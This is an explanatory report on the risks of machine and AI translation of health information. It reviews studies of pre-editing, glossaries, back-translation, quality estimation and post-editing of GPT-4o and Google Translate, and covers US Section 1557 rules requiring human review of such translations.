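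The argument also assumes that no interpreter is available, which is sometimes untrue. Awaab Ishak's doctor used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreting service. The kidney specialist who didn't think a short question was worth a call could presumably have made one. In such cases, the software replaces an interpreter because it is quicker, so it should not be compared with "nothing".

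Critics worry that these small decisions will add up. If staff stop calling interpreters, managers may conclude that the hospital needs fewer of them. Patients who speak rare languages would then lose the service and have to rely on machine translation, which is least accurate for those languages. Cronin and colleagues warn that persistent use of Google Translate could replace interpreter bookings. The Chartered Institute of Linguists has called for protected budgets, which would benefit the professional translators and interpreters among its members.

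The evidence for this effect on budgets is thin. Cronin and colleagues do not give booking figures from before and after staff began using the software. Some of the history also suggests that governments spend too little on language services even without free tools. The Dutch government ended its subsidies for health interpreting in 2012, four years before Google Translate moved to neural networks. Most of the American health departments in the 2013 survey already had no translation budget, when the software was much worse than it is now.

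Much of the use staff describe also supplements interpreting rather than replacing it. British staff used machine translation to greet patients while waiting for an interpreter, or to rebook an appointment when the interpreter did not turn up. A paediatrician described parents who thought of another question after the telephone interpreter had hung up. They typed it into Google Translate, and the paediatrician answered yes or no in English, which they could understand. Getting the interpreter back would have taken about five minutes.

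Funding for interpreters could still shrink gradually, particularly now that machine translations are better and managers have more reason to trust them. A hospital could check by comparing the number of interpreter bookings per patient who needs language help before and after it introduces a translation tool. It would have to look at each language separately, since the same fall in bookings might be harmless for Spanish speakers but dangerous for Somali speakers.

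The lack of alternatives is a much weaker excuse for using machine translation in letters. The trainee psychologist who wrote to patients in Vietnamese and Polish was presumably trying to help people who could not read English, but a letter can usually wait a day for someone to check it. A patient reading it at home also can't see the writer's face or ask what a sentence means.

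## Experiments on preventing and catching errors

When a text isn't urgent, staff can reword it before translation, give the software approved terms, or check the translation. Researchers have tested all of these safeguards, but usually one at a time and in only one or two languages.

### Rewriting the source text

Pre-editing means rewriting a text so that the machine is less likely to mistranslate it. Pym and colleagues tried it on the Catalan vaccination pages. They changed the Catalan words that had caused each known error, ran the new sentences through Google Translate in July 2022 and compared the English and French results with the earlier translations.

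| Version | Catalan | Google Translate's English |
|--|--|--|
| Original | "Fes gestions de forma no presencial amb el sistema sanitari" | "Make arrangements in person with the healthcare system" |
| Rewritten | "Fes gestions en línia amb el sistema sanitari" | "Make arrangements online with the healthcare system" |
| Original | "Si el teu fill o filla és un cas positiu … no es pot vacunar" | "If your son or daughter is a positive case … you cannot be vaccinated" |
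| Rewritten | "Un nen no es pot vacunar si té COVID-19 …" | "A child cannot be vaccinated if they have COVID-19 …" |

The first rewrite replaces "not in person" with "online", so there is no negation for the software to drop. This worked in French too, though some Catalan speakers may find the new phrase too English. The second rewrite gives the verb a subject, so the software no longer has to infer who can't have the vaccine. The original French translation was right about the sick child but switched to "you" in the next sentence, about quarantine, and the rewrite corrected that as well.

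One of their tips looks less dependable. They report that "dosi record" gives "record dose" while "dosi de record" gives the correct "booster dose". Earlier in the same article, though, they say Google Translate turned "dosi de record" into "record dose". The software presumably translated the phrase differently in another sentence or on another day, so a rewrite that works once may need checking again.

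The general rules they draw from these repairs, familiar from most writing guides, are to use short sentences, keep the subject next to the verb, avoid pronouns and spell out anything ambiguous. These rules would help Catalan readers too. But such rules don't always improve a translation. Marzouk and Hansen-Schirra (2019), whom Pym and colleagues cite, found that a controlled language (a restricted style of writing with fixed rules) made no significant difference to neural machine translation between German and English.

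The two results are compatible. Pym and colleagues started with sentences that had already failed and looked for changes that worked, so they were almost bound to find an improvement. Someone who applies fixed rules to a whole text will mostly change sentences that the software would have translated correctly anyway. The Catalan examples therefore show that rewriting can repair a known error, but they are much weaker evidence that following the rules will prevent errors that haven't been identified.

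Pym and colleagues recommend pre-editing with the translation visible on the screen, which makes sense but requires someone who can read the translation. That person could often correct it directly. Informal classroom experiments suggest that pre-editing takes longer than post-editing, so it saves time only when one pre-edited text serves several languages. Suppose pre-editing takes 50 minutes and post-editing takes 20 minutes per language. If pre-editing makes post-editing unnecessary, it saves time from the third language onwards. If someone still has to check every translation, and pre-editing only cuts that work from 20 minutes to 15, it takes ten languages to recover the 50 minutes.

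### Rewording by a language model and translating through Arabic

Nigatu and colleagues tested two automatic methods on their difficult Amharic and Tigrinya sentences. In one, Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, reworded the English before Google Translate translated it. The prompt drew on guidelines for medical translation, which advise writers to use the active voice and avoid figures of speech. In the other, called pivoting, Google Translate went through a third language, translating the English into Arabic and then the Arabic into Amharic or Tigrinya. Arabic is related to both, and Google Translate had handled it well in the pilot.

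Both methods repaired some errors. Google Translate had turned "adhesion", a band of scar tissue, into "adhesives". Llama reworded it as "tissue bands", which was then translated correctly. Llama also converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms, whereas the direct translation had changed the unit but kept the number. Pivoting corrected the sentence in which a "progressing" disease had been translated as improving, because the Arabic was clear that the disease was getting worse.

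Among the 250 hospital sentences in each language, high-risk errors fell by 3.6 percentage points (nine sentences) in Amharic with rewording and by 6.8 points (17 sentences) in Tigrinya with pivoting. Life-threatening errors also became less common but did not disappear. On the WHO pages in Amharic, both methods reduced them to zero, but only one sentence had contained such an error.

The methods also introduced errors. Llama sometimes added details. In one sentence, a patient's "stump" became the remaining part of the hand, although the English had not specified the limb. With pivoting, Google Translate wrongly spelled out more words in the local script instead of translating them. Some pivoted translations were identical to the direct ones.

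Neither method stopped Google Translate from translating "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Rewording can clarify the intended meaning, but it can't add a word missing from Google Translate's vocabulary. Nigatu and colleagues also warn that removing ambiguity may make a wrong translation more convincing, since the patient then reads a clear instruction to take insecticide. They conclude that such methods don't work well when the translation system is poor. They tried only one prompt, and a better model might add fewer invented details, but the missing Tigrinya word would remain a problem.

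### Glossaries and translation memories

A glossary, which is a list of terms with approved translations, can supply the missing word. Translation software can use the approved term in place of the machine's translation. A translation memory stores whole sentences with their approved translations. If a sentence has appeared before, the software reuses the old translation, and if only a few words have changed, it highlights them for the translator. Pym and colleagues point out that a glossary would have prevented "record dose", and that the Catalan health site already listed several glossaries.

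*TICO-19* (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to provide translation memories and glossaries for COVID-19. Translators without Borders, two universities and companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon first met on 20 March 2020, nine days after the WHO declared a pandemic. They had 3,071 English sentences translated into 35 languages and released the results as translation memories. Facebook contributed a glossary of 364 terms in 92 languages and regional varieties, and Google contributed one of 300 terms in 100 languages.

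Even professionals found it hard to produce reliable translations. Editors checked the translators' work, then a second group checked 558 of the sentences again and sent them back until each language scored above 95% for quality. Somali, Dari, Khmer, Amharic, Tamil, Farsi and Marathi needed several rounds, usually because a translator without medical training had misunderstood the English and translated it word for word. A glossary made in a hurry by people without medical knowledge could therefore spread an error to every page that uses it.

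The sentences in the translation memories also limit their usefulness. About four-fifths came from Wikipedia and scientific articles, and only 141 were conversational phrases like "are you having any shortness of breath?" A clinic's vaccine notice would seldom match a sentence about how scientists estimate the spread of a virus. The glossaries are probably more useful for that notice, since words such as "quarantine" appear in all kinds of text.

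Anastasopoulos and colleagues did not test whether their resources reduced errors in health notices. The closest evidence comes from Stasinou, Biberauer and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Human Translation of Public Health Information into Low-Resource Languages*. They trained an English-to-Swahili system on about a million sentences from Jehovah's Witnesses publications and tested it on 71 sentences of COVID-19 advice. It scored 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a human one. Adding about 3,000 sentences from TICO-19 and as many artificial variations on them raised the score to 0.40.

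That is a small gain on a small test, and Google Translate scored 0.485 on the same sentences without any of this. The score fell to 0.30 and 0.33 when the researchers added text in Igbo and Yoruba, which belong to the same broad language family as Swahili. None of these experiments tried forcing a system to use approved terms, which is different from using sentences as training data.

A glossary can cause errors when a word has two medical meanings. If the entry for "discharge" gives the word for leaving hospital, the software may use it in a sentence about pus from a wound. A glossary of terms also doesn't stop the software from losing a "not" in translation.

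### Quality estimation against back-translation

The person deciding whether to use a machine translation often can't read it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared two aids for this decision. One was a back-translation into English, which doctors could compare with the original. The other was quality estimation, an automatic score that predicts a translation's quality without comparing it to a human translation.

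In the experiment, 65 doctors who knew no Chinese each saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese version. The researchers had deliberately included complicated sentences and words with several meanings. The doctors had to decide whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and say how confident they were. They did this first without help, then with either back-translation (35 doctors) or quality estimation (30 doctors). They had to imagine that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal rules.

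Three doctors who read Chinese had judged the translations beforehand. They considered 15 of the 28 adequate and thought nine posed a moderate to life-threatening risk. The quality estimation system was a 2021 version of COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Doctors saw its score as one of three labels: the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

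These labels rated translations too highly. Of the nine risky translations, two received the best label, five the middle one and two the worst. Four of the 14 translations with the best label were inadequate. The middle label also covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a slight change in the score could move a sentence from the worst label to the best.

Even so, quality estimation improved the doctors' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues measured this with a score that rewards justified confidence. A correct decision adds c/5 and a wrong one subtracts c/5, where c is the doctor's confidence in the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is the average over all the sentences, so it can range from −100% to 100%. The average rose from 11.2% to 19.6% with quality estimation and from 7.9% to 8.6% with back-translation, though the second change could easily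 be due to chance.

The dangerous sentences gave a very different result. The table shows how many doctors made the right decision about some of the sentences.

| Subject of the instruction | Risk of the Chinese version | Right with back-translation | Right with quality estimation |
|--|--|--|--|
| Epilepsy and three drugs for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
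| A knee that surgeons had drained | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

A doctor who reads "seizure of seizure" in a back-translation knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a quality estimation label can't show where the problem is. But doctors who used back-translation were worse than the quality estimation group at recognising adequate translations, so it may also have made them more suspicious in general. Withholding every translation would stop all the dangerous ones, but many patients would then go home with English instructions they can't read.

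Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test this. When asked what they would like instead, the doctors most wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and the type of error. They did not have much confidence in using either tool at work, with average ratings on a five-point scale of 2.6 for quality estimation and 1.6 for Google Translate with back-translation.

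### How a back-translation can miss an error

A back-translation can look right when the translation is wrong. On Virginia's vaccine page, "not required" became "no es necesaria" (not necessary) instead of "no es obligatoria" (not mandatory).

Suppose an employee who reads no Spanish checks this sentence by back-translation. The software can correctly translate "necesaria" as either "necessary" or "required". If it chooses "required", the result matches the department's original sentence, and the employee approves the translation. The employee knows that the department meant "mandatory", and doesn't notice that "required" can also mean "needed". People who read the Spanish version may still conclude that they don't need the vaccine.

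A correct translation could produce the same reassuring result, because "obligatoria" can also come back as "required". How much a match should reassure anyone depends on the ratio

p(match | right translation) / p(match | wrong translation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "obligatoria" comes back as "required" 50% of the time and "necesaria" does so 40% of the time. The ratio is only 1.25. If the employee thought beforehand that the translation was as likely to be wrong as right, a perfect match should raise the chance that it is right from 50% to just 56%.

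The software might instead produce "The vaccine is not necessary." The different word is a clue to a possible error, but the employee could easily take "necessary" for a harmless synonym of "required", especially after checking 40 other sentences that day.

A mismatch can be misleading too. Mehandru and colleagues note that back-translation mixes errors from both directions, so a good Spanish sentence may look bad if the software mistranslates it back into English. A second translation system, or a translator who has not seen the original, would be less likely to repeat or conceal the first system's mistakes. Pre-editing would also help. If the English had been "No law forces you to have this vaccine", a back-translation that read "You do not need this vaccine" would have been plainly wrong.

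### Predicting which texts will go wrong

Some software predicts the risk of mistranslation before a text is translated, using only the English. *Predicting Risks of Machine Translations of Public Health Resources* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes one such program, developed from 185 WHO articles on infectious diseases. Two bilingual translators compared Google Translate's Chinese version of each article with the WHO's human translation and found misleading or incomprehensible passages in 100 of the machine translations.

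Most of the errors came from common words, not medical terms. Google Translate turned "domestic" mosquitoes, which breed around houses, into "national" ones. It also changed a sentence about people working or travelling in the forest who are "occasionally" bitten by infected mosquitoes into one about people who occasionally work or travel there. Someone who goes into the forest every day could conclude that the warning didn't apply to them.

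The program counts eight features of an article, including passive verbs, sentences of more than 22 words, and words about time, ability or the body, and estimates the probability that the translation will contain an error. Xie and colleagues trained it on 129 articles and tested it on the other 56, of which 26 had led to errors. The table shows the results with three cut-offs for calling an article risky. The counts were calculated from the percentages they report.

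| Probability needed to flag an article | Error-prone articles flagged | Safe articles wrongly flagged |
|--|--|--|
| 20% | 25 of 26 | 20 of 30 |
| 50% | 23 of 26 | 10 of 30 |
| 80% | 14 of 26 | 6 of 30 |

With the middle cut-off, an editor would check 33 articles instead of 56, but three of the 23 that the program passed would still contain errors. The program is better than the Flesch readability formula, which uses the length of words and sentences and flagged all 26 error-prone articles but also 28 of the 30 safe ones.

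The program may do less well on new articles. In the test, it gave an error-prone article a higher risk than a safe one in about 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In trials within the 129 training articles, the figure was 65%. A version with 22 features scored about 72% both times, so the choice of the eight features may partly reflect the particular articles in the test. The program also rates only whole articles, so someone who reads Chinese still has to find the risky sentence.

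### Post-editing leaflets and pandemic advice

*Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese* (Turner, Dew and colleagues, 2015) describes an early test of post-editing, in which Chinese speakers with a background in health corrected Google Translate's versions of leaflets from American health agencies. Two bilingual raters then compared 20 of the corrected leaflets with the agencies' own human translations, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human translation every time.

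The same team had done much better with Spanish. In an earlier test, raters preferred the human version a third of the time and the post-edited one a third of the time, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. Google Translate still used its older statistical method then, and its Chinese translations needed much more correction. Wrong meanings accounted for 40% of the errors and wrong word order for 22%, and correcting word order can mean rewriting the whole sentence. Some of the more experienced editors said it would often be easier to start again from the English.

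The instructions probably contributed to the problem. Turner and colleagues had told the editors to change only what was necessary, and the raters complained of stiff, word-for-word Chinese. In a follow-up, three editors were told to take as much time as they needed to correct ten leaflets. A single rater preferred the human version of six and considered the other four equal. But the editors worked much more slowly, one of them dropping from 54 characters a minute to 17, which reduces the main advantage of post-editing.

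Even when a professional public health translator post-edited four leaflets under the original instructions, three of five raters preferred the human translation of all four. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because agencies often put their translations through several rounds of review and the post-edited leaflets had only one. The raters' preferences also do not measure how many dangerous errors each version contained.

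Neural translation gave editors better drafts to correct. In the Swahili study, Stasinou and colleagues asked volunteers to rate and correct Google Translate's versions of the 71 sentences of COVID-19 advice. The 16 native speakers whose answers they analysed left about 30% of the translations unchanged and retranslated from scratch only twice. The researchers conclude that post-editing saves time, which is plausible, but they did not measure how long the work took.

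At least one of these volunteers considered the translation harmful for 19 of the 71 sentences. Each sentence had two to six judges, and those with more judges had more chances of an objection, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the translations were dangerous. Some were clearly misleading, though. One changed "do not feel unwell" to "do not feel well", and another changed advice to avoid contact into advice to block communication.

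More fluent output may also make an editor less careful. Xie and colleagues quote the translation researcher Way's warning that neural output can be "deceptively fluent", so that less thorough proofreaders accept sentences that do not translate the original at all. An editor who reads the translation first and checks the English only when something sounds odd will miss these errors.

### Human review of ChatGPT's translations

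The 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues is the most direct test of post-editing for hospital instructions. It compared GPT-4o's translations, professional translations, and GPT-4o translations that a professional had post-edited. Different translators produced the post-edited and professional versions, so nobody could reuse their own wording. Raters saw the versions in random order and without labels.

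The post-edited versions did best overall. Raters preferred them in 46.5% of cases and the professional translations in 28.4%. Post-editing improved GPT-4o's translations most where they had been worst. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality before post-editing and 3.9 after, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations.

| Language | Post-editing time, minutes | Professional translation time, minutes | Overall quality of post-edited version |
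|--|--|--|--|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |

For texts of about 75 words, post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average and translation from scratch took 16.8. In Armenian, the time saved was too small to be sure of, as one would expect when the editor has to replace most of the text.

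GPT-4o's Somali was also poor, but editing it took less than four minutes per text, compared with nine for the much better Spanish. The post-edited Somali scored lower than the professional version for both adequacy and fluency, although its overall quality was similar. The Somali editor may have corrected too little. Editing times probably depend as much on the person as on the language, so a hospital can't assume that quick editing is thorough.

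Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers used only 20 texts and compared ratings of two versions with those of the professional one, on five qualities in six languages. That makes up to 60 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single score.

Brewster and colleagues report no prices, so the financial saving is unknown. Post-editing took 58% less working time, but a translation company may charge by the word or have a minimum fee, and it may not pass the saving on. The times also exclude administration and queueing. When a professional translation takes several days, most of that time is not spent translating, so saving ten minutes of a translator's work will hardly help a family leaving that afternoon unless an editor is available immediately.

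### Which safeguards suit which languages

A safeguard works only against certain kinds of error, and the common kinds differ between languages. In Chinese, Google Translate translated most of the medical terms in the WHO articles correctly but used the wrong meaning of some ordinary words. Clearer English should prevent some of these errors, and back-translation will often reveal them. In Tigrinya, the system had no usable word for "antibiotic", so clearer English made no difference.

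Back-translation could be falsely reassuring in Tigrinya. A system that has learned to pair "antibiotic" with the Tigrinya for "insecticide" may well make the same pairing when translating back, so the doctor would see a perfect match. Mehandru and colleagues tested only Chinese and caution that their results may not apply to languages with less training data. Quality estimation has a similar problem, because it also learns from examples, and low-resource languages have few.

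| Language | Most useful safeguard in these tests | Main weakness |
|--|--|--|
| Spanish | Post-editing of GPT-4o | Smallest gain, since GPT-4o alone was already about as good as professionals |
| Chinese | Post-editing of GPT-4o; back-translation if no editor is available | Back-translation made doctors reject good translations |
| English and French, from Catalan | Pre-editing | Tried only on sentences with known errors |
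| Bengali and Arabic | Post-editing of GPT-4o | Only 20 texts |
| Armenian | Post-editing of GPT-4o | Saved little or no time |
| Somali | Post-editing of GPT-4o | Scored lower than professional translation for adequacy and fluency |
| Swahili | Post-editing of Google Translate | Nobody measured the time or rechecked the corrections |
| Amharic and Tigrinya | Rewording or pivoting, with small gains | Life-threatening errors remained |

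For Amharic and Tigrinya, a medical glossary seems the most promising addition, because Google Translate kept making some of the same mistakes. Nigatu and colleagues recommend collecting translations of medical terms for this purpose. Someone who knows both medicine and the language would have to compile the glossary, and could post-edit the most important leaflets in the meantime.

In 2020, Anastasopoulos and colleagues found no ready-made public translation system for Tigrinya, Dinka or Nigerian Fulfulde, and too little public text to train one. Commercial services have since added languages, including Tigrinya, but people who can check the output are still scarce. For Dinka, the TICO-19 partners had to skip the editing stage because producing a translation was already so difficult.

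## Laws and recommended procedures

United States federal regulations require hospitals and health departments that take federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is important enough. Federal law does not require pre-editing, glossaries or community checks.

### The US rule on machine translation

The requirement comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats a failure to help people with limited English proficiency as discrimination by national origin, and in 2024 it issued detailed regulations on the subject. The paragraph on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online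 copy, gives the text as it stood on 20 July 2026. An organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any of these is true:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

An organisation can skip the review only if the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential, and the language is not complex. HHS's letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), confuses this by describing text that needs no review as text that is not critical, or for which accuracy is not essential, "or" that has no complex language. Read literally, that would let a hospital skip the review of "Do not eat before your operation" because the words are simple. But only the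 regulation is binding, so the hospital still needs a reviewer.

The rule applies to anyone who receives federal health funding, to HHS itself and to the insurance marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, it covers everything a state or local health agency does, not only its federally funded projects. A qualified translator must have shown proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, know the specialist vocabulary and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition does not require a certificate, but HHS warns that an employee's own claim to be proficient is not enough. A receptionist who grew up speaking Vietnamese may be an excellent reviewer, but the county must verify those skills first.

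A vaccine notice will usually meet all three conditions. People need it to find out whether they can have the vaccine and where to go, and a wrong word could lead a pregnant woman to get a vaccine she should avoid. Even a short notice tends to contain "booster", "MMR" or "shot". One person commenting on HHS's proposed rule cited Virginia's "not necessary" page as a reason not to rely on Google Translate alone. HHS repeats the example in its explanation of the final rule (Federal Register, 2024).

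Some other commenters wanted a human to check every machine translation, while insurers and some providers argued that the software could save money. HHS chose the three conditions as a compromise and made some allowance for emergencies. If an ambulance worker has no other way to talk to a patient, machine translation may be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. A county with two days to prepare a notice would be very unlikely to qualify for this allowance.

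The paragraph does not mention translation menus on websites. A county that installs one seems to be using machine translation in the ordinary sense, whereas a reader who photographs the English page with her phone is choosing to use it herself. If the county is using machine translation, a vaccine page with a Google Translate menu is hard to reconcile with the rule, because a translator has no fixed text to review.

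### Changes in federal policy since 2025

In March 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States. It repealed a 2000 order on access to federal services for people with limited English and left each agency to set its own language policy. The Justice Department then took down LEP.gov, a federal website with advice on language services, and withdrew its guidance for organisations that receive federal money. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, points out in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order binds only federal agencies and cannot override a statute. County health departments therefore have the same duties as before. So does HHS in its own health programmes, because Section 1557 applies to it directly.

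HHS has also archived its Biden-era language plan, which included guidance for public health emergencies, according to KFF Health News' *Language Service Cutbacks Raise Fear of Medical Errors, Misdiagnoses, Deaths*. A county can still read the plan for ideas but can't assume it describes current policy.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended protection against sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions and confirms that the others remain in force. The paragraph on machine translation is not listed, so it still applies.

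The July 2026 change is harder to assess. It concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any federally funded programme. HHS's Title VI regulations used to prohibit policies with a discriminatory effect (known as disparate impact) as well as intentional discrimination. For example, an English-only telephone line for booking vaccinations applies the same rule to every caller but excludes those who don't speak English. On 23 July, HHS announced that it was immediately ending liability for such effects. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that HHS did this without asking for public comment.

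One of the deleted provisions prohibited "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* had cited that part of the regulations, along with Title VI itself, as the basis for the duty to help people with limited English. The deletion therefore weakens this older, general duty. But LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI, and the requirement to review machine translations is a separate rule under Section 1557. Applying that rule requires checking whether a qualified translator reviewed the vaccine notice, which can be done without statistics on discriminatory effects.

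That requirement could still be vulnerable. HHS derives the language rules under Section 1557 from the ban on national-origin discrimination, and it now argues that the ban in Title VI covers only intentional discrimination. A county facing enforcement might make the same argument about Section 1557. HHS could also repeal the paragraph. Youdelman told KFF Health News in 2025 that undoing the protections would require a process with public input, but the Title VI change shows HHS does not always think it needs one. A county should check the current text before relying on it.

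### How HHS enforces the rules

HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints case by case. It must give substantial weight to the importance of the communication and can consider how well an organisation's written language procedures work. Youdelman and de Kervor add that people can sue in some circumstances. Even before July 2026, people could not sue over discriminatory effects under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce that part of the regulations.

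HHS says it will keep investigating intentional discrimination and will consider statistical disparities as evidence of it. LanguageLine's *DOJ Scales Back Title VI Civil Rights Protections*, written about a similar Justice Department rule, argues that failing to provide meaningful access is itself intentional discrimination. LanguageLine sells interpreting, so it would benefit commercially from this broad definition. Under a narrower one, a department that knew its Vietnamese page was wrong and left it up would be easier to accuse than one that never checked, which would discourage departments from looking for errors.

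A system based on complaints also works badly for mistranslations, because readers seldom know a translation is wrong. Fewer people may now be able to tell them. KFF Health News reports that Fresno County's health department cut its community health workers from 49 to 20 after losing federal money. Aurora Pedro, who interprets two Mayan languages in Los Angeles, received fewer calls after Trump took office. Los Angeles County's health department said the order and the cuts had not affected its language services.

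### Guidance in England and the European Union

NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advises the organisations that commission these services to avoid automated ones such as Google Translate, because there is no assurance of quality. It is stricter than the American rule in that it applies to all texts, whatever their importance. But this is guidance for commissioners, and Vieira's survey shows that many staff use the software anyway.

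Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule isn't specific to health care, and it's debatable whether it covers a machine translation of something a person wrote. If it does, a health service could satisfy this provision by labelling an unedited machine translation of a vaccine notice, whereas an American county would still need a reviewer. The Catalan health service labelled its translations before the Act, but Google Translate garbled the label.

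### Expert views on unreviewed translations

The American rule requires a review but does not specify how to do it, so a reviewer might compare every sentence with the English or just skim the Vietnamese for anything odd. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a September 2025 paper in which researchers at Harvard and Stanford complained that neither the federal government nor professional bodies had given detailed guidance on using language models for this work.

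Experts also disagree about which texts, if any, can go without review. Kong and colleagues saw potential for using ChatGPT and Google Translate alone for low-stakes written messages from English to Spanish, but wanted professional oversight for everything else. *Introduction to translation technology*, a US government guide, similarly describes machine translation as accurate for simple, routine text but less reliable for complex or idiomatic language.

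Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, is more cautious and would treat AI as an optional aid supervised by clinicians and professional interpreters. In her hypothetical example, a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, the software translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure" without indicating any uncertainty, and the doctor puts off further tests. An interpreter might have asked what the patient meant. Lopez Vera also fears that routine use of AI would make a lower standard of care seem normal for people who don't speak English.

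These two positions differ less than they seem to. Lopez Vera writes mainly about conversations, and she accepts that standardised materials and carefully limited use in well-resourced languages may be worth exploring. She deliberately does not address whether AI is better than no interpreter at all. A hospital could follow both positions by keeping interpreters for consultations and sending routine Spanish reminders without a review, provided it had assessed the reminders against the three legal conditions.

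It is harder to decide in advance which messages are low-stakes. An error in translating "The clinic is closed on Monday" could harm someone who is due a rabies injection that day. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) reports that, with clear rules and quality standards, AI could responsibly expand access to "administrative and educational content". Vaccine notices are also educational content, so the type of document is a poor guide to the risk. It would be safer to ask what a reader might do if each sentence were translated to mean the opposite.

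### Testing each language separately

Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a February 2026 paper by Stanford researchers who want hospitals to judge translation systems by the risk to patients. They note that GPT-4o has done very well in Spanish but does poorly in languages such as Haitian Creole. An average over several languages can hide this difference. In an invented example, a county tests 300 sentences in each of three languages and finds one harmful error in Spanish, five in Vietnamese and 30 in Tigrinya. The rate of harmful errors is 4% overall but 10% in Tigrinya.

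To show that fewer than 1% of translated sentences contain a harmful error, a hospital would need to check about 300 sentences in each language and find no harmful errors. That may be worthwhile for a hospital that translates thousands of discharge sheets a year. But for a county with one ten-sentence notice, checking 300 Tigrinya sentences would take far longer than having a person translate the notice.

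Automatic tests are cheaper than human review. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used five, each intended to make up for a weakness in the one before. They translated the text back into English, compared the translation with a professional one, repeated the back-translation with different models, measured how far the models agreed, and counted the English words left untranslated. A county could use similar tests to reject a bad system early. But models can agree on the same wrong word, so passing these tests is a poor reason to publish a notice without human review.

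*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing a system by its cost, ease of use, languages and proven performance. Performance should count for more than the number of languages. The paper lists 249 languages for Google Translate and 85 for ChatGPT, but a company can offer a language long before the translations are good enough for a vaccine notice.

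Evidence of performance also goes out of date. Elliott and colleagues found 19 studies of machine-translated health information for patients or the public. All five that advised against Google Translate appeared in 2021 or earlier. In one 2019 study, Google Translate's versions of safety advice for parents of one-year-olds scored 4.95 out of 5 in Spanish but below 2 in Vietnamese. A county shouldn't reject today's Vietnamese output because of that score, or assume that the problem has been fixed. Only one of the 19 studies involved members of the public in judging the translations, and none involved patients.

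### Disclaimers and liability

Many health departments add a warning to machine-translated pages. In 2024, the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health warned readers that "no computerized translation is perfect" and referred anyone with questions about accuracy to the English edition, "which is the official version". This is honest, but someone who needs the Vietnamese page probably can't check it against the English one. The warning also doesn't identify which sentences might be wrong.

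Under the American rule, a translation that needs a review still needs one if it carries a disclaimer. HHS recommends warnings for translations that don't need a review, so the Los Angeles disclaimer would suit a page about clinic parking better than one about who should get a vaccine.

Labels that show whether a person has checked the text are more useful. The *Section 1557 Checklist* (2025) from MasterWord, a language services company, cites an industry standard that recommends two labels, "bilingually reviewed translation" (BRT) and "unedited machine translation" (UMT). The abbreviations may help staff, but patients need a sentence in their own language, such as "A computer translated this page and nobody has checked it. Call this number to ask questions in Vietnamese." A person should translate that sentence once, and the department can then reuse it.

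Under Section 1557, an organisation that receives federal money is responsible for making sure that a qualified translator reviews the text, even if it hires a translation company or buys software. Translation software suppliers usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy in their terms of use, so a county that wants a supplier to correct errors within a day should put that in the contract.

Someone injured by a mistranslation would normally have to sue under state law and prove that carelessness caused the injury. That is difficult if no copy of the translation remains, and claims over a public notice may be harder because governments often have some immunity from lawsuits. A disclaimer could help the defendant by showing that the reader was warned, but it could also help the injured person by showing that the defendant knew about the risk and published the text anyway.

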